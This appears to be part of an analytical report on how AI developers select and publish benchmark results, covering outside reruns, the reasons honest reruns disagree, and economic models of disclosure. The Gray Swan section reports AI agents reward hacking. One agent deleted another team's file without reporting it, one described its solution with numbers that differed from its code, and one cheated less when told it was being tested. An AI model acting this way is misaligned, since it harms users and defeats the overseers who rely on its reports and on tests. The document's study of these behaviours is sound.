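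The 212 benchmarks in the first row give a rare indication of how many benchmarks a developer runs in total. METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on them for Mythos 5.1 and other models. Two months later, the launch table for the next generation showed 14 tests. The system card has more, and some of the 212 may be minor or nearly identical, so the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic hid 198 bad results. It does show that a developer can have many times more results than it puts in a launch table and can give an outsider the longer list. METR used the scores to judge whether the model was dangerous, but not to check whether the public ones were representative.

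### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, a security company, can publish results without a developer's permission. It writes its own tests, keeps the questions private and runs them on models after release. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in early December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The benchmark that drew the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

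*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

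The score is the average cheating rate over the 25 scenarios. These are seven of the 20 models tested:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but the order at the top is less certain. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario, and never on the other 24, would also average 0.8%. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and the 3.3-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 would be about 1.7 standard errors. Gray Swan may well have run more variants, but these add less information than the same number of new scenarios would.

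Other tests give quite different rates for the same model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a set of tasks that offer an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. On one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

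This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, it casts doubt on every cheating rate, including Gray Swan's, because a model that behaves better when it knows about a test may also behave better when it guesses that there is one. Private questions stop developers from training on the answers, but they don't stop a model from recognising an artificial situation. A low rate could therefore mean only that a model rarely cheats in tests.

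peralice also had trouble deciding what to count. Automatic graders marked some of Fable's runs as cheating, and these looked at first like mistakes by the graders. On closer inspection, the model had described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made a material difference to what the solution did. A test that looks only for tampering with the score would miss this.

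AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. A second AI model reads the full record of the first model's reasoning and actions and flags cheating. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the second model may miss some cases. Gray Swan's definition includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, which a model can do without breaking an explicit rule.

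The results in developers' cards differ from those of these tests, and sometimes vary within a single card. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported signs of deception in 2.1% of responses in a sample typical of real ChatGPT use, down from 4.8% for o3. On coding tasks that OpenAI had designed to tempt the model into false claims, the rate was about 17%, down from 47% for o3. The lower rate is a better guide to what an average user will encounter, while the higher one better shows what happens when a task goes wrong. A developer could publish only the lower rate, about an eighth of the other, without saying anything false.

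Neither figure is comparable with Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is for a much newer model and covers actions as well as false statements. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 covers "blocker deception" separately, apparently meaning agents that hide an obstacle instead of reporting it. The agent that deleted another team's file could do well on such a test if it didn't lie about the deletion.

The results of Gray Swan's misuse tests depend just as much on what it counts. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries with Astra and about 12 with Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. But a determined attacker will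 try more than once, and a developer would have good reason to prefer the single-attempt rate in its launch post.

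## What reruns of published scores have found

Gray Swan writes its own tests, so its results can't confirm or contradict a developer's published score. That requires rerunning the developer's own test. On one simple question-and-answer test, developers' published scores were only about a point higher than the scores outsiders got. Comparisons that cover more tests have found larger gaps, which are much harder to explain. But outsiders have rerun only a small share of published scores, and an honest rerun can differ from the original for many reasons.

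### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
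| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by its own standard error. None of the eight results went beyond 1 in either direction, and the threshold for statistical significance was 1.96. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many answers, as xAI did for Grok 3 on AIME.

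These tests would have missed quite a lot of inflation, though. To count as significantly different, Grok 4's published score would have needed to be 3.9 points above Epoch AI's, and Claude Opus 4.1's 6.3 points above.

Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. Mistral has to be left out because it never published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a figure from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven gaps add up to 8.0 points, an average of 1.1. If the errors in Epoch AI's seven scores are independent, the standard error of that average is

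√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. An average inflation of five points is very unlikely on these figures, but one or two points fits them well.

The calculation treats the developers' scores as exact and Epoch AI's method as unbiased. It also uses standard errors that are probably too large for comparing the two scores. Most of each standard error comes from which 198 questions happen to be in GPQA Diamond. The developers used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores and left the gap between them unchanged. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the test, which gives 3,168 answers, and variation between runs would by itself produce a standard error of less than one point.

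The gaps vary less than Epoch AI's standard errors would suggest. Their standard deviation is 1.0 point, so the standard error of the average is 1.0 / √7, or about 0.4. With only seven models, this gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average gap. By this second calculation, the developers' scores really were higher than Epoch AI's, by about two questions out of 198. The difference is small, but the best models in late 2026 were only one or two questions apart on this test.

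The choice of models also matters. Epoch AI calls its eight a "curated subset", and at least one model outside it had a much larger gap. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are).

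### A larger gap over 15 benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship programme SPAR, covers many more scores and finds a bigger difference. Donahue, a SPAR fellow, explains in *About This Project* (2026) that the main aim was to measure the gap between American and Chinese AI. Donahue also matched 194 scores from developers with outsiders' scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly.

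The average hides a lot of variation. An interval of that width from 194 pairs implies that the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With so much spread, a minority of very large gaps could account for most of the average. The distribution is also skewed towards large positive gaps, so the typical one is probably smaller than five points. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives an example from GPQA Diamond in which the two scores for MiMo-V2-Flash differ by just 0.2 points, much like Epoch AI's results. (The page calls this gap typical of the overall average, which it clearly isn't.)

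Some of the five points could come from the matching. An AI model decided which names referred to the same model or benchmark, and judged whether the two test settings were the same when the records didn't give them. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards the reasoning versions of models. The interval is probably too narrow, because the same models and the same 15 benchmarks appear in many of the pairs.

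The two studies don't necessarily conflict. GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks to run, and Donahue's pairs cover 14 other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where the scaffold strongly affects scores, the developers' scores in the earlier comparison averaged 5.4 points higher than Vals AI's. An average gap of about five points across many kinds of test is therefore plausible, but neither figure separates inflation from differences in setup.

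### Most scores have only one source

This comparison needs two scores, and usually only one is available. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions into one database. In June 2026, the database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of its 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party.

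The study gives two figures for how often different reporters' scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a percentage test. One is 7.2% of the combinations with several reporters, and the other is 51.9%, or 94 of 181 groups of scores.

Reuel and colleagues call the two counts equivalent and don't explain why they differ, but the reason is probably that they have different denominators. The 7.2% is a share of all the roughly 898 combinations with several reporters. The 51.9% is a share of the 181 groups in which different organisations reported the same metric, making their scores comparable. Two organisations' scores for the same model on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. For example, the database stores one organisation's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as "COT correct" and keeps it separate from ordinary accuracy.

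If all 181 groups come from the 898 combinations, at least 717 combinations had no two scores to compare. The first count, 7.2%, treats these as agreements, so it makes agreement look far more common than it was. About 65 combinations contained a disagreement, which is at least 36% of those with two or more scores to compare.

The 51.9% probably overstates the problem, because the threshold doesn't account for chance error. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, two more correct answers add 6.7 points, which would count as a divergence. The threshold also applies to the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which tends to grow as more organisations report.

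Misidentified models and benchmarks may add to the apparent disagreement between scores. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. In one of the study's examples, two organisations gave a model called Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may well have tested different models.

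Developers sometimes report lower scores than independent testers do. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The lower figure comes from LLM Stats, which according to SPAR collects developers' own scores, and the higher one comes from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

Repeating a test properly requires its settings, and the database rarely has them. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings, temperature and maximum answer length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported a score, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of this information and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. Developers may disclose somewhat more than this, because a setting described in a system card counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database. System cards can be incomplete too. Reuel and a teammate, Mike Hardy, looked up OpenAI's internal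 test of how often GPT-6 Astra makes things up. TNW reports that they found the system card "doesn't even include the number of test items".

Scores that come only from the developer are most common for agentic benchmarks, in which a model acts over many steps. They make up 15.1% of agentic results, compared with 0.8% of safety results. Agentic scores also most need a second measurement, because they depend most on the scaffold. The safety figure may understate how common developer-only scores are, because a public database is unlikely to contain many of the private weapons tests in developers' system cards.

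The database is also incomplete. It lists GPT-5's FrontierMath score as coming only from the developer, although Epoch AI runs that test itself on leading models. New models have few outside scores partly because independent checks take time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) puts the delay after a launch at weeks to months, by which time most of the news coverage is over.

### Why honest reruns disagree

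Even a multiple-choice test requires testers to choose settings such as the prompt and temperature. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond used four different prompts, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1.0. When Epoch AI varied these two settings for one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much, so the prompt may not have caused the difference. But the highest and lowest averages would count as a disagreement under Reuel and colleagues' threshold.

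The way a tester connects to a model can have a larger effect on its score. Developers offer access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model, and some offer more than one. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own API and a widely used standard one.

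Many companies host the same open-weight model, and its score can also depend on the host. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same, and every model's scores varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests because they received too many, and others returned empty or unfinished answers. Some cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. The largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, and several hosts didn't allow that many. One host didn't receive the reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high.

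In this experiment, Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which made the differences between hosts larger. For its published results, it normally reruns the test until the errors are gone, which may be too much work for a smaller organisation. The hosts also made more mistakes with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with an established one, so the earliest reruns after a launch are likely to be the least reliable.

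The scoring program can introduce errors of its own. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The models had often failed to write their answers in the required format, and the program gave those answers no points.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, reports a more extreme case. Google's Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark's rule leaves out unreadable answers, so the model scored 100%. The same output would score 0.2% if unreadable answers counted as wrong.

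Most of these problems lower the score, because a cut-off answer or a failed connection almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The developer knows its own model and has probably fixed such faults before publishing, so honest reruns should come out a little below honest published scores. This could explain all of the one-point gap on GPQA Diamond and possibly much of Donahue's five-point gap.

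Reruns that match published scores also call for caution. Epoch AI says that testers of open models often have to experiment with different hosts until they can replicate a known score. This is a sensible way to find faults, but testers who keep looking for errors while their result is too low, and stop when it matches, will agree with the developer more often than testers who never saw the published score. Epoch AI doesn't say that it did this for the eight models in its comparison.

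### What a failed rerun can show

The gap between two scores has several possible parts:

published score − rerun score = inflation + difference in settings + errors in the rerun + chance

A rerun measures only the total gap between the published score and the new one. Attributing that gap to inflation requires ruling out its other three parts, which is hard because the developer's settings are usually missing.

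An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose five of every 100 published scores are inflated by ten points, and a rerun always exposes them. Suppose also that a faulty setup makes one in five reruns of an accurate score fall ten points short. If outsiders rerun all 100 scores, 24 will fall short, of which 19 are accurate and only 5, or 21%, are inflated. If a second team repeats the reruns and makes its mistakes independently, about four of the accurate scores will fall short both times. A score that fails twice then has about a 57% chance of being inflated. In practice, two teams may well share a mistake, for instance by using the same host.

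OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example of a misleadingly low outside score. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which surprised the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work the game out again. Changing these two settings raised the model's score on the public set of games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

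OpenAI had an obvious reason to look for faults in a test on which its model did badly. Developers have much less reason to investigate an outside score that is too high, so their corrections will tend to raise scores. ARC Prize had also kept the official scaffold simple on purpose, so it wasn't broken. But the case shows that a threefold gap in scores can come entirely from settings.

A failed rerun is better evidence about the product. If a careful outsider can't get the published score with the settings that customers have, most customers probably won't either, whatever the cause. Epoch AI's result for o3 on FrontierMath was useful in this way, even though it couldn't show that OpenAI's December figure was wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussions about open models on Hugging Face and found that some users had trouble reproducing reported results.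 Only 12 of the discussions were about benchmarks, so this seems to be a minor concern for most users.

### Reruns of models from late 2026

Epoch AI's eight models are all from 2025 or earlier, and there is less evidence on newer ones. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents in a company respect the limits of their authority, helps with the question of chance. It repeated part of its own test on five current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. The rerun checked whether the models' first scores were biased, because those for 22 of the 100 tasks came from records left over from designing the tasks.

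The rerun detected no overall shift in scores. The average change was 0.3 points, well within chance, and no model's overall score moved by more than 1.33 points, though that was enough to swap the top two models. The changes were limited partly because the team reran only 22 of the 100 tasks and kept the old results for the rest. If the other 78 are about as unpredictable, repeating the whole test would produce changes about √(100/22), or 2.1, times as large. The same team ran the test both times with the same settings, so two outside teams could hardly hope for a much smaller disagreement.

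OpenAI's headline score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9%. ARC Prize, an outside organization, got the same figure with the scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features, so the number was accurate.

ARC Prize's full table also helps explain a change that OpenAI made to its reported score just before the launch. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave the score as 98.6%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at the maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower, at "high". OpenAI most likely replaced one accurate score with a higher one. A rerun would have reproduced either score. Readers can see the choice only because ARC Prize published the results for all six effort levels.

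### Selection that survives a successful rerun

Some lucky scores will pass a rerun even if the luck was considerable. Suppose a developer tries many prompts and scaffolds on a benchmark and publishes the best result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that the score will be too high by roughly

σ × √(2 ln H) / √M

where H is the number of configurations the developer tried, M is the number of questions, and σ is the spread of results on a single question. Going from 10 configurations to 100 increases the error by about 40%, while using four times as many questions halves it. In the study's simulations, two systems were equally good but one had more configurations to choose from. That system appeared to win between 71% and 88% of the time.

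Part of the winning configuration's advantage is that it happens to suit these particular questions. Only new questions would remove this part of the advantage, so an outsider who repeats the test with the same configuration and questions will confirm the score.

Outsiders can detect some of this selection by rerunning models in different configurations. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that search engines can compare, with many reasonable prompts and compared each model's published score with the results. Most published scores were above the median for their model, whereas only about half should have been if developers had picked prompts without regard to the score. The paper likens this to researchers trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable one, and notes that a developer can do it unintentionally. Some of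 the gap may have a fairer explanation, since a developer may have trained its model to work with one particular prompt.

None of these methods can reveal a result that the developer left out. A rerun starts from a published number, so outsiders could confirm every score in a launch table and still know nothing about the tests that aren't in it. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA Diamond score held up reasonably well in Epoch AI's comparison, but the comparison gave no information about the unreleased version that Meta had entered on Chatbot Arena.

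Outsiders learn more about the results a developer left out when they choose the tests themselves. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis ran its usual tests on GPT-6 Astra and gave it an overall score of 61, the same as the model it replaced. Astra was much less likely than the earlier model to make things up, but it was worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. Rerunning OpenAI's published tests would have revealed these weaknesses only if those tests had covered the same skills.

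The choice of tests may matter even more for DeepSeek. The blog Live in the Future compares two estimates of how far the company trails the leading American models. DeepSeek claimed a gap of about two months, based on benchmarks it selected for its own report. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found a gap of eight months, using tests it had committed to in advance. The blog concludes that self-reported benchmarks exaggerate China's position by a factor of four. That is too strong, because two of CAISI's tests had private or partly private questions, so contamination of the public tests could explain some of the difference, and a US agency isn't a neutral judge of Chinese models. DeepSeek's published scores and CAISI's estimate could both be accurate. Even then, outsiders wouldn't know whether DeepSeek had run the less flattering tests and left them out, or had never run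 them.

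## What economic models of disclosure say about chosen results

Readers had to judge DeepSeek without knowing whether it had run the less flattering tests. Economists have studied buyers in this position since the early 1980s. Their best-known result is that a seller ends up disclosing everything, because buyers take silence as bad news. That result holds only if buyers know what information the seller has, and readers of a launch table usually don't. Later work on sellers who show a few of their many results fits AI launches better, though its conclusions are more mixed.

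### How silence unravels

Suppose a new AI model could score 20, 40, 60 or 80 on some test, each equally likely, and only its developer knows the score. If every developer kept quiet, buyers would assume the average of 50. A developer with a 60 or an 80 would do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, buyers know that a silent one has a 20 or a 40, so they assume 30. A developer with a 40 then gains by publishing too. Only developers with a 20 stay silent, and buyers can work out their score anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

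Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that buyers' skepticism pushes even a monopolist, who has no rivals to stand out from, to disclose quality. In Grossman's example, a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples may be vague about their contents but can't lie. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on a box, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller writes nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty.

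Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always reveal everything and have buyers value the product at what the data justify, so he will give a vaguer report only if it leads to a valuation at least as high. But buyers who understand his motives value products correctly on average. Since their valuation is never too low, it can't ever be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing from a vague report.

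Both proofs assume that buyers can check the seller's claims and that disclosure costs nothing. They also assume that buyers know which things the seller has information about. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom admitted was an extreme assumption. Milgrom suggested studying a seller whose number of results is random and can't be verified, but didn't pursue the idea.

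A developer can withhold a poor result if buyers are unsure whether it has a result at all. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso use this kind of framework in *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, and credit it to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). Shishkin (2023) gives the example of a drug company whose trial results may not have come back yet. In the example with four possible scores, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test. Buyers who see no score will then expect a score of about 43, so a developer that scored 20 or 40 does better by staying silent.

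### One pass from five tests

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes each hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown. This is much closer to an AI launch. Anthropic gave METR one model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and its launch table for the next generation had 14 tests. Milgrom's buyer would assume that on any unlisted test, the new model compares with its rivals no better than it does on the weakest of the 14.

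How much a chosen result is worth depends on how many the developer chose from. Suppose a good model passes any test with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.4. Before seeing any results, a reader thinks the two are equally likely. The developer runs N tests and shows one pass if it has one. The reader's belief that the model is good should then be

(1 − 0.3^N) / [(1 − 0.3^N) + (1 − 0.6^N)]

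because 0.3^N and 0.6^N are the chances that a good and a bad model fail every test. With one test, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 0.64. With five, a good model has at least one pass 99.8% of the time and a bad one 92.2% of the time, so belief rises only from 0.50 to 0.52.

| Tests run | Belief after seeing one pass | Belief if the developer has no pass to show | Correlation between belief and truth |
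|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

A reader who sees one pass, and doesn't know how many tests the developer ran, can't choose between 0.64 and 0.52. The reader can guess the number of tests, but the answer then depends on the guess. If the reader initially thinks one test and five tests are equally likely, their belief after seeing the pass should be 0.56. That is slightly below the midpoint because a developer who ran five tests is more likely to have a pass to show than one who ran a single test.

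The calculation treats the tests as independent. Real benchmarks overlap, so the right belief after seeing one pass picked from five tests would lie between the two figures.

Showing more results helps. If the developer runs five tests and shows three passes, the reader's belief should be 0.73, compared with 0.84 if those three were the only tests run.

The last column of the table is relevant to how much choice a developer should have over which results to report. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, found that limiting the seller's choice can sometimes make disclosures more informative. In the example, a rule that named one of the five tests in advance would raise the correlation from 0.19 to 0.30.

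But some freedom can be better than none. With two tests to choose from, the correlation is 0.32, slightly higher than with one. A pass is weaker evidence of a good model than it was with one test, but a developer who can't produce a pass in two tries probably has a bad model. The advantage is small and depends on what the reader needs. Someone who only wants a yes-or-no answer, and says yes to any pass, will be right 65% of the time with one test and 63.5% with two.

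### When a chosen result is better than a random one

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the best of several results with the same number of results picked at random. Either can inform readers better, depending on the distribution of chance errors, and in particular on how often a very large lucky error occurs.

Take ten equally good variants on Chatbot Arena, each with a chance error of 10 rating points. The errors follow the normal bell curve, on which very lucky scores are rare. The best of the ten will be about 15 points too high on average, but it will usually land close to that average, with a typical variation of only about 6 points. A reader who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract 15 points and get a more precise estimate than a single random variant would give. (The average of all ten scores would be better still, with an error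 of about 3 points.)

With exponential errors, which have a longer upper tail, selection harms the reader. Reporting the best of ten results raises the typical variation from 10 points to about 12, because the best result is occasionally an extremely lucky one. An AI benchmark could have errors like this if a scoring fault sometimes produces a very high score, as with Gemma 4's 100% on a cybersecurity test. The Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, is an intermediate case in which selection shifts the scores upwards and changes nothing else.

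If the errors are normally distributed and the seller has enough results to choose from, a single chosen result reveals the product's quality almost exactly, because the best of many ratings is still higher for a better product. In the pass-or-fail example, the chosen result reveals almost nothing, because a pass is the best possible result for both a good model and a bad one. A saturated benchmark is more like the pass-or-fail example. If most leading models can reach the top of at least one test, a near-perfect score on a test the developer picked is weak evidence of which model is best.

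The favourable result also requires readers to know or work out how many results the reported one was chosen from. Di Tillio and colleagues consider a researcher who secretly decides how much data to collect. Their reader can't see the amount but correctly infers it from the researcher's costs and motives. If collecting data is cheap enough and the errors follow a suitable distribution, this reader does better with one chosen result than with any number of unselected ones, after accounting for the cost of studying the data. A reader of a launch post would need to know how many variants, prompts and scaffolds the developer finds worthwhile to try, and few people outside the company do.

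### Testing in private

A developer that tests in private decides how much to test as well as what to show. In several economic models, readers gain from private testing because a developer runs more tests when it has something to hide or prove.

Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, modeled a biased researcher whose effort nobody else can see. The researcher does more research than they would if others could see it, discloses all of it, and ends up worse off. Put simply, readers who expect 20 experiments and see 12 will assume the other eight went badly, so the researcher has to run all 20 and show the results. The extra research can benefit society, so compulsory disclosure can do harm by reducing it. Henry also found cases in which the researcher withholds evidence, and these make compulsory disclosure more attractive.

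*Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) studies someone who runs tests one after another in private and can hide the failures. If the tests are accurate enough, this person can still persuade a sceptical reader by showing many successes. The five-test example illustrates a possible reason. With the same numbers, a good model needs about 14 tests on average to collect ten passes, while a bad one needs 25. If each test costs $1,000 and convincing buyers is worth $20,000, only a developer that knows its model is good will try, so ten passes are convincing evidence.

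If convincing buyers is worth $1 million, a developer with a bad model will pay for 25 tests, so ten passes are no longer convincing. Buyers would have to demand more than 400 passes to make the attempt unprofitable. That is why Felgenhauer and Schulte found that persuasion becomes impossible when the stakes are too high and the seller can show only a limited number of results. AI launches seem to fit this description. A Stanford team spent $2,300 on many attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task, far less than a successful launch is worth, and a launch table has room for only a dozen or so tests.

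A system card has room for far more results. In Felgenhauer and Loerke's *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (2017), the seller designs the experiments and can reveal as many outcomes as it likes. Private testing then persuades readers less often than public testing but gives them better information. Readers' decisions also improve as the seller's stakes rise, whereas high stakes ruin persuasion in the other model. Much of this difference probably comes from how many results the seller can show. If so, that would be a reason to trust a long list of results more than a short one from the same company.

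In the model in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022), a seller gathers evidence and can pay a third party to certify it. Readers always prefer the seller to gather the evidence in secret, and they even prefer certification to cost something.

Safety tests can work differently, because the developer may act on a bad result without publishing it. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that tests a product and a regulator, with a higher safety standard, that decides whether the product stays on the market. Suppose both are initially 85% sure that the product is safe. The regulator wants to be at least 80% sure, while the company would settle for 50%. Testing may produce proof of safety or proof of danger. If it produces neither, confidence gradually falls to 70%, because proof of safety would probably have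 turned up by then.

If the regulator can watch the tests, the company may stop when confidence that the product is safe reaches 80%, because it still wants to sell the product and another stretch of testing without proof would get it withdrawn. If the tests are private, the company can finish testing, report any proof of danger, and otherwise stay silent. The regulator can then infer from the company's silence that it found no proof of danger. If proof comes twice as fast for safe products as for dangerous ones, silence should leave the regulator about 93% sure that the product is safe, and both sides are better off than with public tests.

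This works only if the regulator's and the company's standards differ enough. When they are close, the company would run all the tests even in public, so secrecy only lets it hide inconvenient findings. The company must also care enough about safety to act on proof of danger. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is some evidence that a developer will do this, at least when the result is bad enough.

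### How well the assumptions fit the launches

The cases differ a good deal in what readers could check and how much they knew about the missing results:

| Case | Could readers check the result? | Did they know what they weren't seeing? | Could they discount it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes, OpenAI named the 23 omitted tasks | Yes, to between 71.4% and 76.0% |
| Gemini Ultra on MMLU | Not at launch | Partly, the technical report compared several methods | Yes, with the other methods' scores |
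| Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena | Not with the downloadable model | No, the 27 private variants came to light later | Not at launch |
| o3 on FrontierMath | No | No | Only by guessing |
| Grok 4's missing safety report | No | Partly, an adviser said xAI had run the tests | Yes, by assuming bad results |
| Anthropic's speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2" | Only METR could | Partly, they knew there was an estimate | Yes, by assuming just under two |

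Anthropic's sentence about its research speed closely resembles Grossman's apples example. Higher figures were more worrying, so a sceptical reader should have assumed the highest figure consistent with the sentence. That figure is just under two, close to the 1.97 that METR found in the private figures. The same reasoning wouldn't have revealed that Anthropic thought the true factor might exceed two, because a reader who took the sentence literally would have ruled that out.

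Readers have more reason to assume the worst about an unpublished result once they know it exists, as happened with Grok 4. At first, they could suppose that xAI had skipped the safety tests, which would be a different failing from hiding the results. After xAI's adviser said the company had run the tests, it became reasonable to assume the results were bad, and the model card xAI later published did report worrying biology capabilities. But since xAI did eventually publish, slow paperwork could also explain the silence.

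Unravelling should work best for famous public tests, because everyone knows that the developer could have run them and outsiders can usually run them after launch. As the theory would predict, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored below Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. Yet more than half of the launches of 2025 left out AIME 2025. Differences between products explain some of these omissions. But when so many developers leave a test out, readers don't treat its absence as bad news, so developers have no reason to publish a poor score.

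For most other choices, such as prompts, scaffolds, checkpoints and internal tests, readers don't know how many a developer tried, so they are in the same position as the reader who can't choose between 0.64 and 0.52.

### Whether expert buyers already discount launch claims

The most serious objection to worrying about selective reporting is that professional buyers know a launch table is advertising. They discount its claims, consult independent rankings and test the models on their own work. If they discount correctly, selective reporting wastes developers' effort but doesn't mislead buyers.

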